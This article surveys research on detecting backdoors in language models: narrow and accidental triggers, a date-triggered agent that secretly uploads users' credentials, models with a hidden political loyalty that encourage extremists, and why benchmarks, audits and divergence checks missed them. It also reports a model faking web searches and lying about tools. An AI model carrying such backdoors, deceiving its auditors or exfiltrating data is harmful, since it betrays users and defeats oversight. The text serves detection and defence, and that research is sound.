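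The cues that trigger a trained behavior can be surprising. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on data that included answers in the persona of Hitler, under the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They wanted to tie the persona to that instruction so that it would not appear elsewhere. Most of the resulting models almost never called themselves Hitler when there was no system prompt. But some often did when the prompt was "When roleplaying, be funny!", and even when it was "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

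Planted triggers can be narrower than accidental ones. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a backdoor whose trigger cites a particular section of an internet standard. The researchers expected the model to respond to any technical authority followed by a section number. They tried 42 prefixes, including other standards, other sections and small spelling changes, and the results ruled out a pattern that broad. Only a few experiments support this difference between planted and accidental triggers, but if it holds generally, real queries are more likely to contain an accidental trigger than a planted one.

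The developer's intent matters more after a customer discovers the backdoor. The customer can report an accidental association to the developer and wait for a better version, but if the developer planted the backdoor, the customer has reason to distrust the next version too.

### Triggers made of ordinary in-domain words

Zhang and Pei (2026) show in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* that the trigger can be an everyday term from the advertised field, such as the drug name donepezil in a medical assistant. If a test misses such a trigger, the mismatch between advertised and actual use is not the cause, because a large enough set of medical questions will mention the drug.

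The product page may even be the better source of probes. Suppose the assistant is advertised as covering 1,500 drugs, and the tester asks one question about each. One probe in 1,500 then contains the drug name that acts as the trigger. If only one real query in 5,000 mentions that drug, a probe drawn from real queries would be less than a third as likely to contain the trigger.

When such a test finds no backdoor in a model that can use tools, it is especially worth checking whether the grader examined the tool calls, because the payload may be there even when the written answer is good.

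Accidental triggers can also fall within the advertised use. Murray and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a PHP function called "purchaseVoucher", modelled on an existing one called "getInvoiceList", and warned that the request was dangerous and probably illegal. Vouchers and invoices are common in business software, so a tester could easily have written that request from the description of a coding assistant.

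Combinations of ordinary words are harder to classify. If one word appears in 1% of probes and another in 0.5%, and they occur independently, both appear in one probe in 20,000. At the firing rate and grader sensitivity assumed earlier, a 95% chance of detection would take about 95,000 probes. Related words occur together more often than that in real requests, especially long ones that cover several problems, whereas prompts written from a product page usually deal with one task each. A trigger can therefore consist entirely of words from advertised subjects and still be far more common in real requests than in the probes.

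### Backdoors that stop firing on unfamiliar inputs

A backdoor may fire at different rates on probes and on real queries, because a model learns it from particular poisoned examples and may not apply it to inputs that look different. The calculations so far have assumed that the rates are equal.

Liang, Liang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, tested this with OpenFlamingo, a model that answers questions about pictures. They redrew the training pictures in an expressionist or a realistic style with an image generator, poisoned 5% of the examples so that the trigger would make the model describe a picture as a banana, and tested the models on pictures in the original style. The small patch from BadNets, normally a reliable trigger, set off the backdoor in only 8% of the test pictures after the expressionist training and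 14% after the realistic training. A pattern blended across the whole picture still worked at least 98% of the time.

The result depended on the trigger type and on how much the pictures had changed. A trigger based on an image's low-frequency parts worked 51% of the time after the expressionist training but only 1% after the realistic training, where the mismatch with the test pictures was greater. The patch kept a high success rate as long as about a tenth of the training pictures were in their original style.

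The same thing happens with text. Wang and colleagues, studying languages as triggers, poisoned one set of common-sense questions so that French would set off the payload. The payload appeared for 97% of the French questions in that set, 74% of French science questions and 6% of French questions about everyday physical tasks. A tester using the first set would probably find the backdoor with one French question, while a tester using the physical-task questions would need about 50 in French for a 95% chance of finding it.

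In these experiments the input still contains the trigger, so strictly the firing rate falls, not the trigger mass δ. But if French sets off the payload only in certain kinds of question, the trigger could also be defined as the combination of language and question type. Under that definition δ is lower, because fewer real queries contain the whole combination. Both descriptions give the same chance of detection as long as the loss is counted only once.

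This lower firing rate protects users, but it also makes the backdoor harder to find with their queries. In the coding assistant example, 10,000 real queries had a 96% chance of exposing the backdoor at a firing rate of 0.7, but have only about a 24% chance at 0.06. If the attacker poisoned a set of tidy programming exercises, prompts from the product page that contain the trigger could activate the backdoor more reliably than real requests do, because they look more like the poisoned data.

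Attackers can make a backdoor lose less of its effect when the task or style changes. Wang and colleagues designed further training that makes a language backdoor work across more tasks. Liang and colleagues scored how well each backdoor survived a change of style, with 1 meaning no loss. Their improved version of the patch raised its average score from 0.318 to 0.682. An accidental association can also carry over to a very different task without an attacker's help. If CrowdStrike's explanation is right, DeepSeek-R1 learned its associations from training on political values, and they affected the PHP code it wrote.

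## Planted backdoors that ordinary tests did not find

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows for certain why R1's code gets worse when certain names appear, or how many other names have the same effect. By contrast, researchers who plant a backdoor themselves know the trigger, so they can measure how often it works, run the tests that an uninformed buyer would run, and work out why those tests missed it.

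### A date that benchmark questions leave out

*SilentCall*, from September 2026, tested six agents that send the user's credentials to an outsider when the system date falls in 2026. Three had 4 billion parameters and three had 8 billion. Each agent received 1,000 software requests dated 2026 and 1,000 dated earlier. Each uploaded the credentials on at least 996 of the 2026 requests and at most six of the earlier ones.

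The researchers also trained a control at each size on the same conversations without the poisoned copies. On requests with an earlier date, the controls made the tool call that the user wanted about 88% of the time, and the poisoned agents did so 88% to 90% of the time, so a buyer would have had no reason to prefer a control on those requests. The original models, before fine-tuning, did so only 57% and 60% of the time.

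All the models then took 18 benchmarks on general knowledge, reasoning, coding, common sense, tool use and safety. These are the average scores:

| Size | Original model | Control | Poisoned agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 52.1 | 44.9 | 45.5 to 46.2 |
| 8 billion parameters | 55.5 | 56.0 | 55.4 to 56.1 |

The smaller poisoned agents scored about six points below the original model. The control also fell, by 7.2 points, so the fine-tuning probably caused the drop, not the backdoor. The larger agents scored about the same as the original.

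Scores on some individual tests differed more than the averages did. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the small control scored 67.3 and one of the poisoned agents scored 56.6. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the same poisoned agent scored 30.0 and the control scored 11.1. The poisoned agents trained on twice as many examples, and there was only one control at each size, so these gaps could come from longer training or from chance. Neither gap would lead a buyer to suspect that a date or an upload was a trigger.

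To check whether poisoning had also damaged the agents' values more generally, the researchers tested them on four benchmarks for truthfulness, social bias and needless refusals. The large poisoned agent scored 55.6 on truthfulness, close to the control's 55.3, though both were well below the original model's 67.0. The poisoned agents did better than the controls on the refusal benchmark. The only sizeable gap in the controls' favor was 7.7 points on one of the bias benchmarks, at the larger size.

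A benchmark score is an average over questions. If a share ε of the questions contain the trigger, and the payload lowers the score on each by Δ points, the average falls by εΔ. Benchmark questions normally come without a system date, so for this backdoor ε is zero and the average doesn't change. If one question in a hundred had carried a 2026 date and a large agent had failed every such question, its average would have fallen by about half a point, which is less than the difference between the best and worst of the three large poisoned agents.

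The backdoor would probably not have made the agent fail those questions anyway, because the payload does not interfere with the task. In 95% to 97% of the uploads, the agent also made the tool call the user wanted. Only two of the 18 benchmarks, τ²-Bench and GTA, test tool use, and a grader who compares answers with the correct ones has no reason to penalize an upload. In these tests, none of the six agents ever mentioned the upload in its written replies, whereas the original model mentioned it in over 90% of its replies when the researchers showed it the same tool call and result.

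The benchmarks missed this backdoor because they did not use a 2026 date, and most of their graders would have missed it even with the right date. Neither rarity nor weak elicitation explains the miss. A single software request with a 2026 date exposes the backdoor more than 99% of the time if the grader reads the tool calls. In 2026, an operator who puts the current date in the system prompt sends the trigger with every request. A tester working in 2025 would have had to think to set the date forward.

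A tester who never thought of the date would also have caught five of the six agents by sending the 1,000 requests with an earlier date and reading every tool call, because each of the five uploaded credentials at least twice. One of the detection methods that worked in *SilentCall* also relies on checking tool calls. However, the requests came from the same source as the training data, and an agent may misfire less often on other kinds of work.

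A backdoor is much easier to find when the attacker uses too little harmless training data. The researchers trained many more versions of the smaller agent with different amounts of poisoned and harmless data. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the harmless ones, the agents often uploaded credentials regardless of the date, and only 7 of 27 working backdoors misfired on 2% of requests or fewer. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the harmless ones, 31 of 36 working backdoors misfired that rarely. All of these results come from one family of models, one trigger and one payload.

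### Models loyal to one politician

A tester can put a date into a system prompt in a few seconds, but has to act out the trigger used in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026). The models in that paper are secretly loyal to one politician, referred to as A. If a user has extreme views and wants to act on them in a way that would help A, the model encourages the user and may supply practical steps, even for violence. If the user is merely worried about A, the model suggests something like joining an advocacy group. It refuses to help extremists who support other politicians.

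Lamerton and Roger trained models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters and tested each on 200 new conversations that contained the trigger. At every model size, the payload appeared in about 70% of these conversations, compared with at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme intent and at most 1% of those about a different politician.

The true firing rate may be a little lower, because the language model that graded the conversations over-reported loyalty. Lamerton and Roger checked 14 of the triggered conversations it had flagged and agreed with 12. If that proportion holds generally, the rate is closer to 60%. Even then, three triggered conversations would expose the backdoor 94% of the time, so an auditor's main difficulty is thinking to include one in the tests.

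Lamerton and Roger audited the models at five levels of knowledge. At each level they used five "static" techniques, which work from a fixed list of prompts:

- **Interrogation:** The auditor asks the model whom it secretly serves, when, and how.
- **Assistant prefill:** The auditor writes the beginning of a confession, breaks off at "My loyalty is to", and lets the model finish the sentence.
- **Scratchpad prefill:** The auditor does the same in what looks like the model's private notes.
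- **Base-model generation:** The auditor drops the chat format and has the model continue a text about an assistant with a secret loyalty.
- **Model-completed user turns:** The auditor opens the conversation, and the model writes both sides of the rest.

The auditors sent each technique's ten handwritten prompts three times each, which gives 30 responses for every combination of technique, model and level. The table shows how often they detected the loyalty in the three models.

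| Level | What the auditor knows | Highest rate for any one technique | Rate for all five techniques together, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | They can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the situation that sets off the loyalty | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician's name | 17% | 3.3% to 6.0% |
| 5 | Everything | 33% | 4.7% to 16.7% |

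With zero detections in 30 responses, the true detection rate could still be as high as 11%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. That interval treats the responses as independent, but three answers to the same prompt may well be alike. If they were always alike, the 30 responses would count as only ten, and the limit would rise to 28%. The zeros are more convincing together, since all five techniques produced nothing at three levels on three models.

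The definition of success was strict too. A confession counted only if the model named A, described the extreme supporter and admitted to encouraging extreme acts. If an auditor at level 2 had obtained only A's name, Lamerton and Roger would have recorded a failure, even though the name would have been an excellent lead.

At the lower levels, the audits failed because the auditors' questions did not match the trigger, rather than because the product page did not match real use. The auditors were already looking for something hidden, but a question about the model's loyalties does not contain the trigger, an extremist who wants to help A, so ε was practically zero. They were relying on the model to describe its own backdoor, which its training did not require it to be able to do. A version that Lamerton and Roger trained without any counterexamples had a much broader trigger, which fired in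 39% of conversations with extremists who opposed A and in 19% of those about other politicians. The static audits found nothing in that version at the first three levels either.

One success at level 4 shows how the trigger can get into a conversation by accident. The auditor told the largest model that A was its target, asked what activated its loyalty, and let it write both sides of the conversation from there. The model wrote an extremist user who asked for concrete plans, and by the third turn it was giving operational guidance.

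### Why knowing the situation was not enough

The zero at level 3 seems odd because those auditors knew what kind of user sets off the payload. The other set of audits helps explain it. These used Petri, an automated tool that holds whole conversations with a model and can play a character. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 of these conversations for each model at each level. At level 3, Petri's instructions said that the user had to have extreme tendencies and want to help someone, but did not say whom. Lamerton and Roger read the transcripts from the first three levels and found the payload in none of them.

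A probe with only one of the trigger's two parts is hardly better than a probe with neither. Suppose 100 politicians could plausibly be A, and the auditor plays a supporter of a different one in each of 20 conversations. The chance that A is one of those 20 is 20%. With a firing rate of 70%, the auditor has only a 14% chance of seeing the payload.

An auditor at this level could instead test every politician on the list. Lamerton and Roger say that testing every combination of politician and situation would identify the loyalty, but they consider it too expensive because each combination might need 20 conversations. That is true if both parts are unknown, since 100 politicians and 100 possible situations would require 200,000 conversations. But an auditor who already knows the situation needs only 2,000. That is a lot for a student project but not for a large company or a government institute,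 so the miss at level 3 was partly due to budget.

### When the auditor has the whole trigger

At level 5, Lamerton and Roger told Petri everything, instructing it to play angry, disillusioned people who support A and are willing to take extreme action. The payload appeared in 40%, 50% and 40% of the audits of the three models, in order of size, compared with 70% in the earlier test conversations. These percentages are imprecise because each model had only 20 audits.

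The same instructions produced loyal-looking responses from models that had never been trained to be loyal. The untrained version of the smallest model gave them in 70% of audits, compared with 40% for the backdoored version. An extremist who keeps pressing a weak model can get bad advice from it without any trigger, so the smallest model's level 5 result is not evidence of a backdoor.

A comparison with other politicians helps to separate the two explanations. Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 audits of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians in A's place. A's results stood out on three of Petri's four measures, including how concerning the conversation was. The static techniques also had a higher detection rate for A (18%) than for the others (4% to 8%). When they repeated the Petri comparison at level 4, where the auditor did not know the situation, A no longer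 stood out.

People who hunt for backdoors by hand also come across false leads. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes one participant's attempt at a challenge in which everyone knew the models had backdoors. Another language model wrote a long list of prompts, many of which drew strange responses. One model answered "banana" with an endless string of bananas. Other responses included references to *The Lord of the Rings*, claims to be ChatGPT or Claude, and sudden passages of German. But some of these behaviours also appear in the original DeepSeek-V3, and the participant thought the bananas might just mean that the model was damaged.

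The clearest case of weak elicitation comes from three further versions of Lamerton and Roger's 7-billion-parameter model, trained on poisoned examples mixed with at least seven times as much ordinary data. These models had firing rates of 56% to 65% in the test conversations. In Petri's level 5 audits, the payload appeared in 0, 3 and 0 of the 20 conversations with each model. If the two models that scored zero had fired at the same rate in the audits as in the test conversations, each would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing no payload in 20 conversations.

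Petri had the right politician and the right kind of user, so neither a mismatched topic nor rarity explains why it missed the backdoor. Its conversations differed in some other way from the ones that set the backdoor off. Lamerton and Roger suggest that the training produced an especially narrow behaviour, and that a well-resourced attacker with better data could make it broader. If so, the backdoor failed in the same way as the French trigger that Wang and colleagues studied, which stopped working on unfamiliar types of question.

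The instructions suggest another reason an informed audit could fail. At level 3, they listed a third condition for the payload, which was evidence that the situation is real and that the user is not a researcher. The level 5 instructions told Petri to play an ordinary person but left that condition out. The models may have learned to rely on signs of a real situation, and Petri's characters may not have provided enough of them. The experiment did not test this. It would be worth testing because, if this explanation is right, the remedy would be more realistic conversations rather than more conversations.

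### Comparing the suspect with the original model

A tester who has the original model does not need to look for bad behaviour at all. It is possible to measure how much the suspect differs from the original and to investigate if the difference is large. Lamerton and Roger report such a measure for responses in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. At each position in a response, the original model gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability P, and the suspect gives it a probability Q. The divergence at that position is

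Σ P log(P/Q)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. Averaged over all positions, it was below 0.006 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for the three main models and the version without counterexamples.

A divergence of 0.006 nats is small. Pinsker's inequality implies that the two models' probabilities for any set of next tokens differ on average by at most the square root of half the divergence, which is 5.5 percentage points here. The actual difference may be much smaller.

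But Lamerton and Roger had trained the models to keep this number low. About 15% of the training signal came from WildChat conversations, where they penalized the models for departing from the original. The low divergence mainly shows that the penalty worked, and a loyalty planted without it might change ordinary conversations more. The result also shows that an attacker can prepare for this comparison, because anyone can download WildChat and train with the same penalty.

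The measure is also an average, so it has the same weakness as a benchmark score. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contained the trigger and its responses diverged by 5 nats, a very large difference. The average would rise by only 0.0005 nats, about a ninth of the 0.0043 that Lamerton and Roger measured for the 7-billion-parameter model. A tester could not distinguish that rise from the ordinary effects of fine-tuning.

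A larger divergence did not make the loyalty easier to detect. The three models with diluted training data diverged from the original about five times as much as the undiluted model of the same size did. Yet at level 4, no static technique detected their loyalty in more than one of 30 responses, compared with up to five of 30 for the undiluted model.

Ordinary inputs do set off some simple backdoors. Lamerton and Roger planted one in the same 7-billion-parameter model, with the trigger "I'm getting fed up with this sunset" and a declaration of love for A as the payload. At one point in training, the model declared its love on 21% of inputs that did not contain the phrase. The rate eventually fell to 1%, but even then, about 300 probes without the phrase would give a 95% chance of seeing the payload, as long as they were like the inputs in that test.

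### One query with the trigger

*Trust from afar*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, turns the comparison with an original model into a formal test. The test is for a customer who uses a model over the internet and wants to know whether the provider is really running the model it advertises. The customer sends the provider prompts called challenges and tests statistically whether the responses fit a trusted version of the model, which the customer has for reference. The paper applies the test to altered versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Some were fine-tuned or compressed, some were adapted to the challenges, and some had a backdoor.

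In these tests, the choice of challenges affected detection more than the type of alteration did. One adaptive version could switch its behaviour to pass challenges made of repeated tokens, but a single challenge of mixed types exposed it. A backdoored version passed challenges from every ordinary source tested, but challenges written with knowledge of the trigger exposed it with only one query.

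The backdoored GPT-2 shows the mismatch in its simplest form, because it was compared with a trusted model, and that test does not depend on a grader's definition of misbehaviour. Any sufficiently large change in the responses should count against the suspect, whether or not it looks harmful. GPT-2 still passed because its responses showed no detectable change without the trigger. In the benchmarks for the credential-stealing agents, better questions would not have been enough, because most of the graders did not look at tool calls.

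The single query is a best case, because the researchers already knew the trigger. Even a query that contains the trigger does not always work. Petri's 20 failed conversations with two of Lamerton and Roger's diluted models show that an informed tester can need many attempts. GPT-2 is also far smaller and simpler than the models that companies sell today.

*Trust from afar* also points out that a provider could run the honest model during the audit and switch to another one afterwards. No choice of challenges or statistical test of the responses can rule this out on its own. The researchers propose that the provider attach a zero-knowledge proof to each response, which would confirm cryptographically that a particular model produced it while keeping the model's weights secret. This would stop the provider from switching models, but it would not help a buyer whose only copy of the model already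 has the backdoor, because the proof would correctly confirm that the backdoored model had answered.

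## Drawing probes from real user queries

Most testers, unlike the researchers in *Trust from afar*, don't know the trigger, so they can't write it into a query. But some user may have already typed it, so testers can send users' past requests to the model as probes. How much this helps depends on how far those requests differ from the prompts that testers write.

### How different test prompts are from ordinary use

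Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. She measured similarity in two ways. The first compares the words in two texts, giving more weight to rare words. The second uses a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

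Benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the real queries on the first measure, and 0.19 and 0.055 on the second. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries on both measures.

Some gap was bound to appear, because texts on a single subject, such as recipes, resemble each other more than they resemble a broad mix of texts. Kaur also calculated the distances between whole collections. By those measures, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020).

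Kaur warns that LMSYS-Chat-1M represents ordinary use, not attacks. A benchmark of harmful requests could differ greatly from ordinary use and still resemble what attackers send, which is what its designers want. She knows of no large public collection of real attacks and thinks building one matters more than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

The comparison also provides little information about any particular trigger. One rare word hardly changes an average similarity score, so two collections could look almost identical even if only one mentions the region that triggers the coding assistant's backdoor. Neither AdvBench nor HarmBench was based on a product page. Kaur's figures show that a popular type of safety test differs from ordinary use, but they don't measure ε or δ.

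### Use outside the stated purpose

Uses outside a product's stated purpose are easier to see when that purpose is narrow, and some of the best recent figures are for coding agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) classifies about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. In 13% of them, the main product was data analysis or prose rather than software. That share rose from about 10% to 20% over the period. The figures exclude sessions that ran without a person taking part, which make up a substantial share of activity.

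OpenAI originally designed its agent, Codex, for software development. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that software work still accounts for the largest share of tasks, but that people also use Codex to draft documents, analyse data, and help with hobbies and personal finances. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the number of non-developers using Codex has grown 137-fold on personal accounts and 189-fold on organisational accounts since August 2025, though multiples that large usually mean there were few such users to begin with.

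Whether this counts as use outside the claimed domain depends on which description the tester reads. Johnston and colleagues now call Codex a "coding and work platform", which covers a memo or a spreadsheet. OpenAI describes one of the models behind it, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, more narrowly in its system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks), as coding-focused and not intended for general-purpose chat applications.

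The 13% figure probably understates how much unexpected material coding agents receive. Anthropic gives the example of a lawyer who builds a script to flag missing clauses in a folder of contracts. The task is ordinary coding, but the contracts may contain names of companies, people and places that a tester would never get from a product page.

An operator could try to keep users within the claimed domain by telling the assistant to refuse everything else. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They wrote instructions for 21 single-purpose assistants, including one that books medical appointments, and gave them exam questions on unrelated subjects. Assistants built on three large open-weight models answered 12% of these questions on average. When the researchers disguised the questions, for example by presenting an exercise on fractions as part of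 a compliance audit, the assistants answered about 83%, according to the paper's results table. The paper's text gives 70.72% as the failure rate, but that figure is the drop in the refusal rate.

This benchmark shows which questions such assistants will answer, but not how often people ask them. Still, an operator cannot assume that the assistant will refuse questions outside its advertised subject, so triggers in those questions may still matter.

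### Replaying past conversations with a new model

OpenAI has developed a way to test a model on real requests before anyone uses it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call the method Deployment Simulation. It is a form of replay, in which a new model answers the openings of past conversations. It has five steps:

1. The researchers take recent conversations with a model that is already in use and pick user messages from them at random. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest.
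2. The new model writes the next response, under conditions as close as possible to those in the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. For each known or newly found kind, the researchers fix the instructions for a grader and count how often it appears. That rate is the forecast for the new model.
5. After the release, they apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates with the forecast.

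The new model writes only one response in each conversation, so the user never reacts to it. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns but found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

They analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four ChatGPT models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment or praise for extremism. The other nine were mostly deception, such as inventing the result of a web search. About 700,000 of the conversations were with GPT-5.4, and they used these to check their forecast for that model. About 200,000 were with each of the three earlier models.

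Replaying 200,000 requests, a large sample for a backdoor test, gives a 95% chance of seeing the payload at least once if the trigger appears in one request in 42,000. This figure comes from the detection formula, using the firing rate and grader assumed for the coding assistant, and it assumes the grader would recognise the payload. Detecting an unfamiliar payload depends on the automated audit, which Williams and colleagues assume will find any new behaviour that appears at least ten times. If the audit needs all ten appearances, the trigger has to appear in about one request in 8,000 for the same 95% chance.

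Replayed requests also look less like a test. Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use. The copies labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests. The traditional tests were often recognizable from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

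This should help with backdoors that fire only when the conversation resembles real use. A backdoor could still rely on a cue that nothing prompted GPT-5.2 to check for. For instance, the earlier answers in a replayed conversation come from the old model, and an attacker could train the new model to behave well after text in another model's style.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test set that also consists of real requests, but ones OpenAI selected because earlier models had responded badly to them. The set covers only nine of the harmful-content categories, which gives 27 comparisons across three releases. In 13 of these, the rate of misbehaviour in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in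 seven (54%).

The difference comes from five cases. In three of them, Challenging Prompts made no prediction because the prompts about extremism produced no violations from any of the models. The researchers counted these ties as errors. In the other ten cases, replay was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven times, a much smaller lead.

The ties are also informative. GPT-5.4 produced no extremist content when tested on the difficult extremism prompts, but it did in 4.6 of every 100,000 responses in real use. This is not evidence of a backdoor, but it shows that targeted prompts can miss behaviour that users encounter. Replay correctly predicted that the rate would go up.

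Predicting a rate is harder than predicting whether it will rise or fall. Before seeing the results, Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4. The first was that replay would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming they would match GPT-5.2's. The data did not support this. Replay did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The table shows some of replay's largest successes and failures, as rates per 100,000 responses.

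| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast by replay | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A single category could change the average substantially. Replay would have come out ahead if fabricated facts were excluded, and would have done much worse if lying about tools were excluded. Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between the two models, which made "no change" a hard forecast to beat. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was closer in eight.

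This failure matters less than it might seem when the goal is to find a backdoor. If the old model did not have the backdoor, a forecast that assumes nothing has changed implies that the new model does not have it either. That forecast would be accurate for most new models, but it would miss the one the tester needs to catch.

The second hypothesis was that replay would forecast rates better than Challenging Prompts. Replay did better in the final analysis (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not treat that as confirmation because they had corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes. They had also improved the replay method after GPT-5.4 came out, though before looking at how the model behaved in use. The third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about 0.003% of responses, and their audit found none.

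Across all the releases, the typical forecast was reasonably close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. OpenAI has also begun to publish such forecasts, which lets outsiders check them. In the system card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of responses would comply with its harassment policy, which means about 47 violations per 100,000. The actual rate in use was about 63 per 100,000.

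### The behaviour that replay found and then underestimated

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something, which Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking. They know of no other significant new form of misalignment in ChatGPT traffic during the period. When they later replayed older conversations with GPT-5.1, the automated audit detected the behavior, so running the audit before the release would have warned OpenAI.

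Calculator hacking is the closest these studies come to discovering an unknown backdoor. Nobody had written a test for it, and it appeared in response to ordinary, innocuous requests. But it is only one case, and it was easy to find because it was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in all of the forecasts. A backdoor with a rare trigger may appear only a few times.

Replay's later forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. In a replay of 200,000 conversations, the predicted rate would produce about three cases and the real rate about 70. If the behavior had been new in GPT-5.4, three cases might have been too few for the audit to detect it.

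Williams and colleagues looked for the source of such errors by replaying users' conversations with GPT-5.4 through the same model. The model and the requests now matched real use, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come mainly from the test environment, such as tools that did not work as they do in the product. They then compared this replay with the original one, which gave GPT-5.4 requests that people had sent to GPT-5.2. Only the requests differed between the two replays, so the difference in results showed how much the change in users' requests mattered.

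The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated the replayed responses differently from the live product, and they have since fixed it. The two kinds of error can partly cancel each other, so a forecast may look accurate partly by luck.

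In the detection formula, an environment error lowers the firing rate. If the coding assistant's firing rate fell by a factor of 21, the chance of finding its backdoor with 10,000 real queries would drop from 96% to 14%.

The factor of 2.5 for changes in users' requests is harder to apply to backdoors. Harassment and invented facts can come up in many kinds of conversation, so their rates change gradually as the mix of conversations changes. But a backdoor may depend on one name, such as a region's. If an earthquake puts that region in the news a week after the tester collects the requests, the backdoor's trigger mass could rise a hundredfold while the rate of every tracked misbehaviour stays much the same.

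### Public conversations as a substitute

Only OpenAI can replay private ChatGPT conversations. Outside testers can use WildChat, a public dataset of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish their chats. To test how well WildChat works as a substitute, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 of its conversations with each of five OpenAI models and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with those in real use.

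The forecasts for the three most recent models were off by a factor of about three on average. In a direct comparison of the two sources, Williams and colleagues report an average error of 2.44 times with WildChat and 1.75 times with recent private conversations. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat requests at a rate similar to that in real use, even though people wrote those requests more than a year before the model existed.

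The forecast errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or to be working in the background, as for the other categories. A few enormous misses probably account for much of that figure, because 95% of all the forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 or less. Even so, WildChat is of little use for testing agents, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% were only a greeting.

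Outside testers also usually cannot read a model's private reasoning, but this turned out to be a smaller handicap. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. Hiding the reasoning should matter less when the payload is insecure code or an unwanted tool call, since the grader can see it without the reasoning.

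Another of their experiments shows why a good overall score is little evidence that a model has no backdoor. They collected responses to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models made by four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each response was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, the automated auditing tool that Lamerton and Roger used, the two methods ranked the models almost identically. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly reflect common faults, such as made-up facts and badly judged refusals. If one of those models had a backdoor whose trigger appeared in one prompt in 2,000, the 10,000 prompts would contain it about five times, and three or four extra bad responses would hardly affect the model's ranking.

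Collections of real requests can also differ greatly. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compares a larger version of WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among the least active users, programming made up 14.5% of WildChat conversations and 5.1% of Copilot conversations, while creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%, respectively. Real queries from a different product can therefore miss a trigger, much as prompts based on a product page can, because they may underrepresent the requests that the tested model's users send.

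Newer public collections cover some chatbots much more than others. *ShareChat* (2025) covers five, and one of its analyses includes about 102,000 conversations with ChatGPT but only 946 with Claude. A company that is about to replace one assistant with another may have a better source in its own records, because its staff's old requests are the most likely to contain its office address, its suppliers' names and the software it uses.

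### How replay can lose the trigger again

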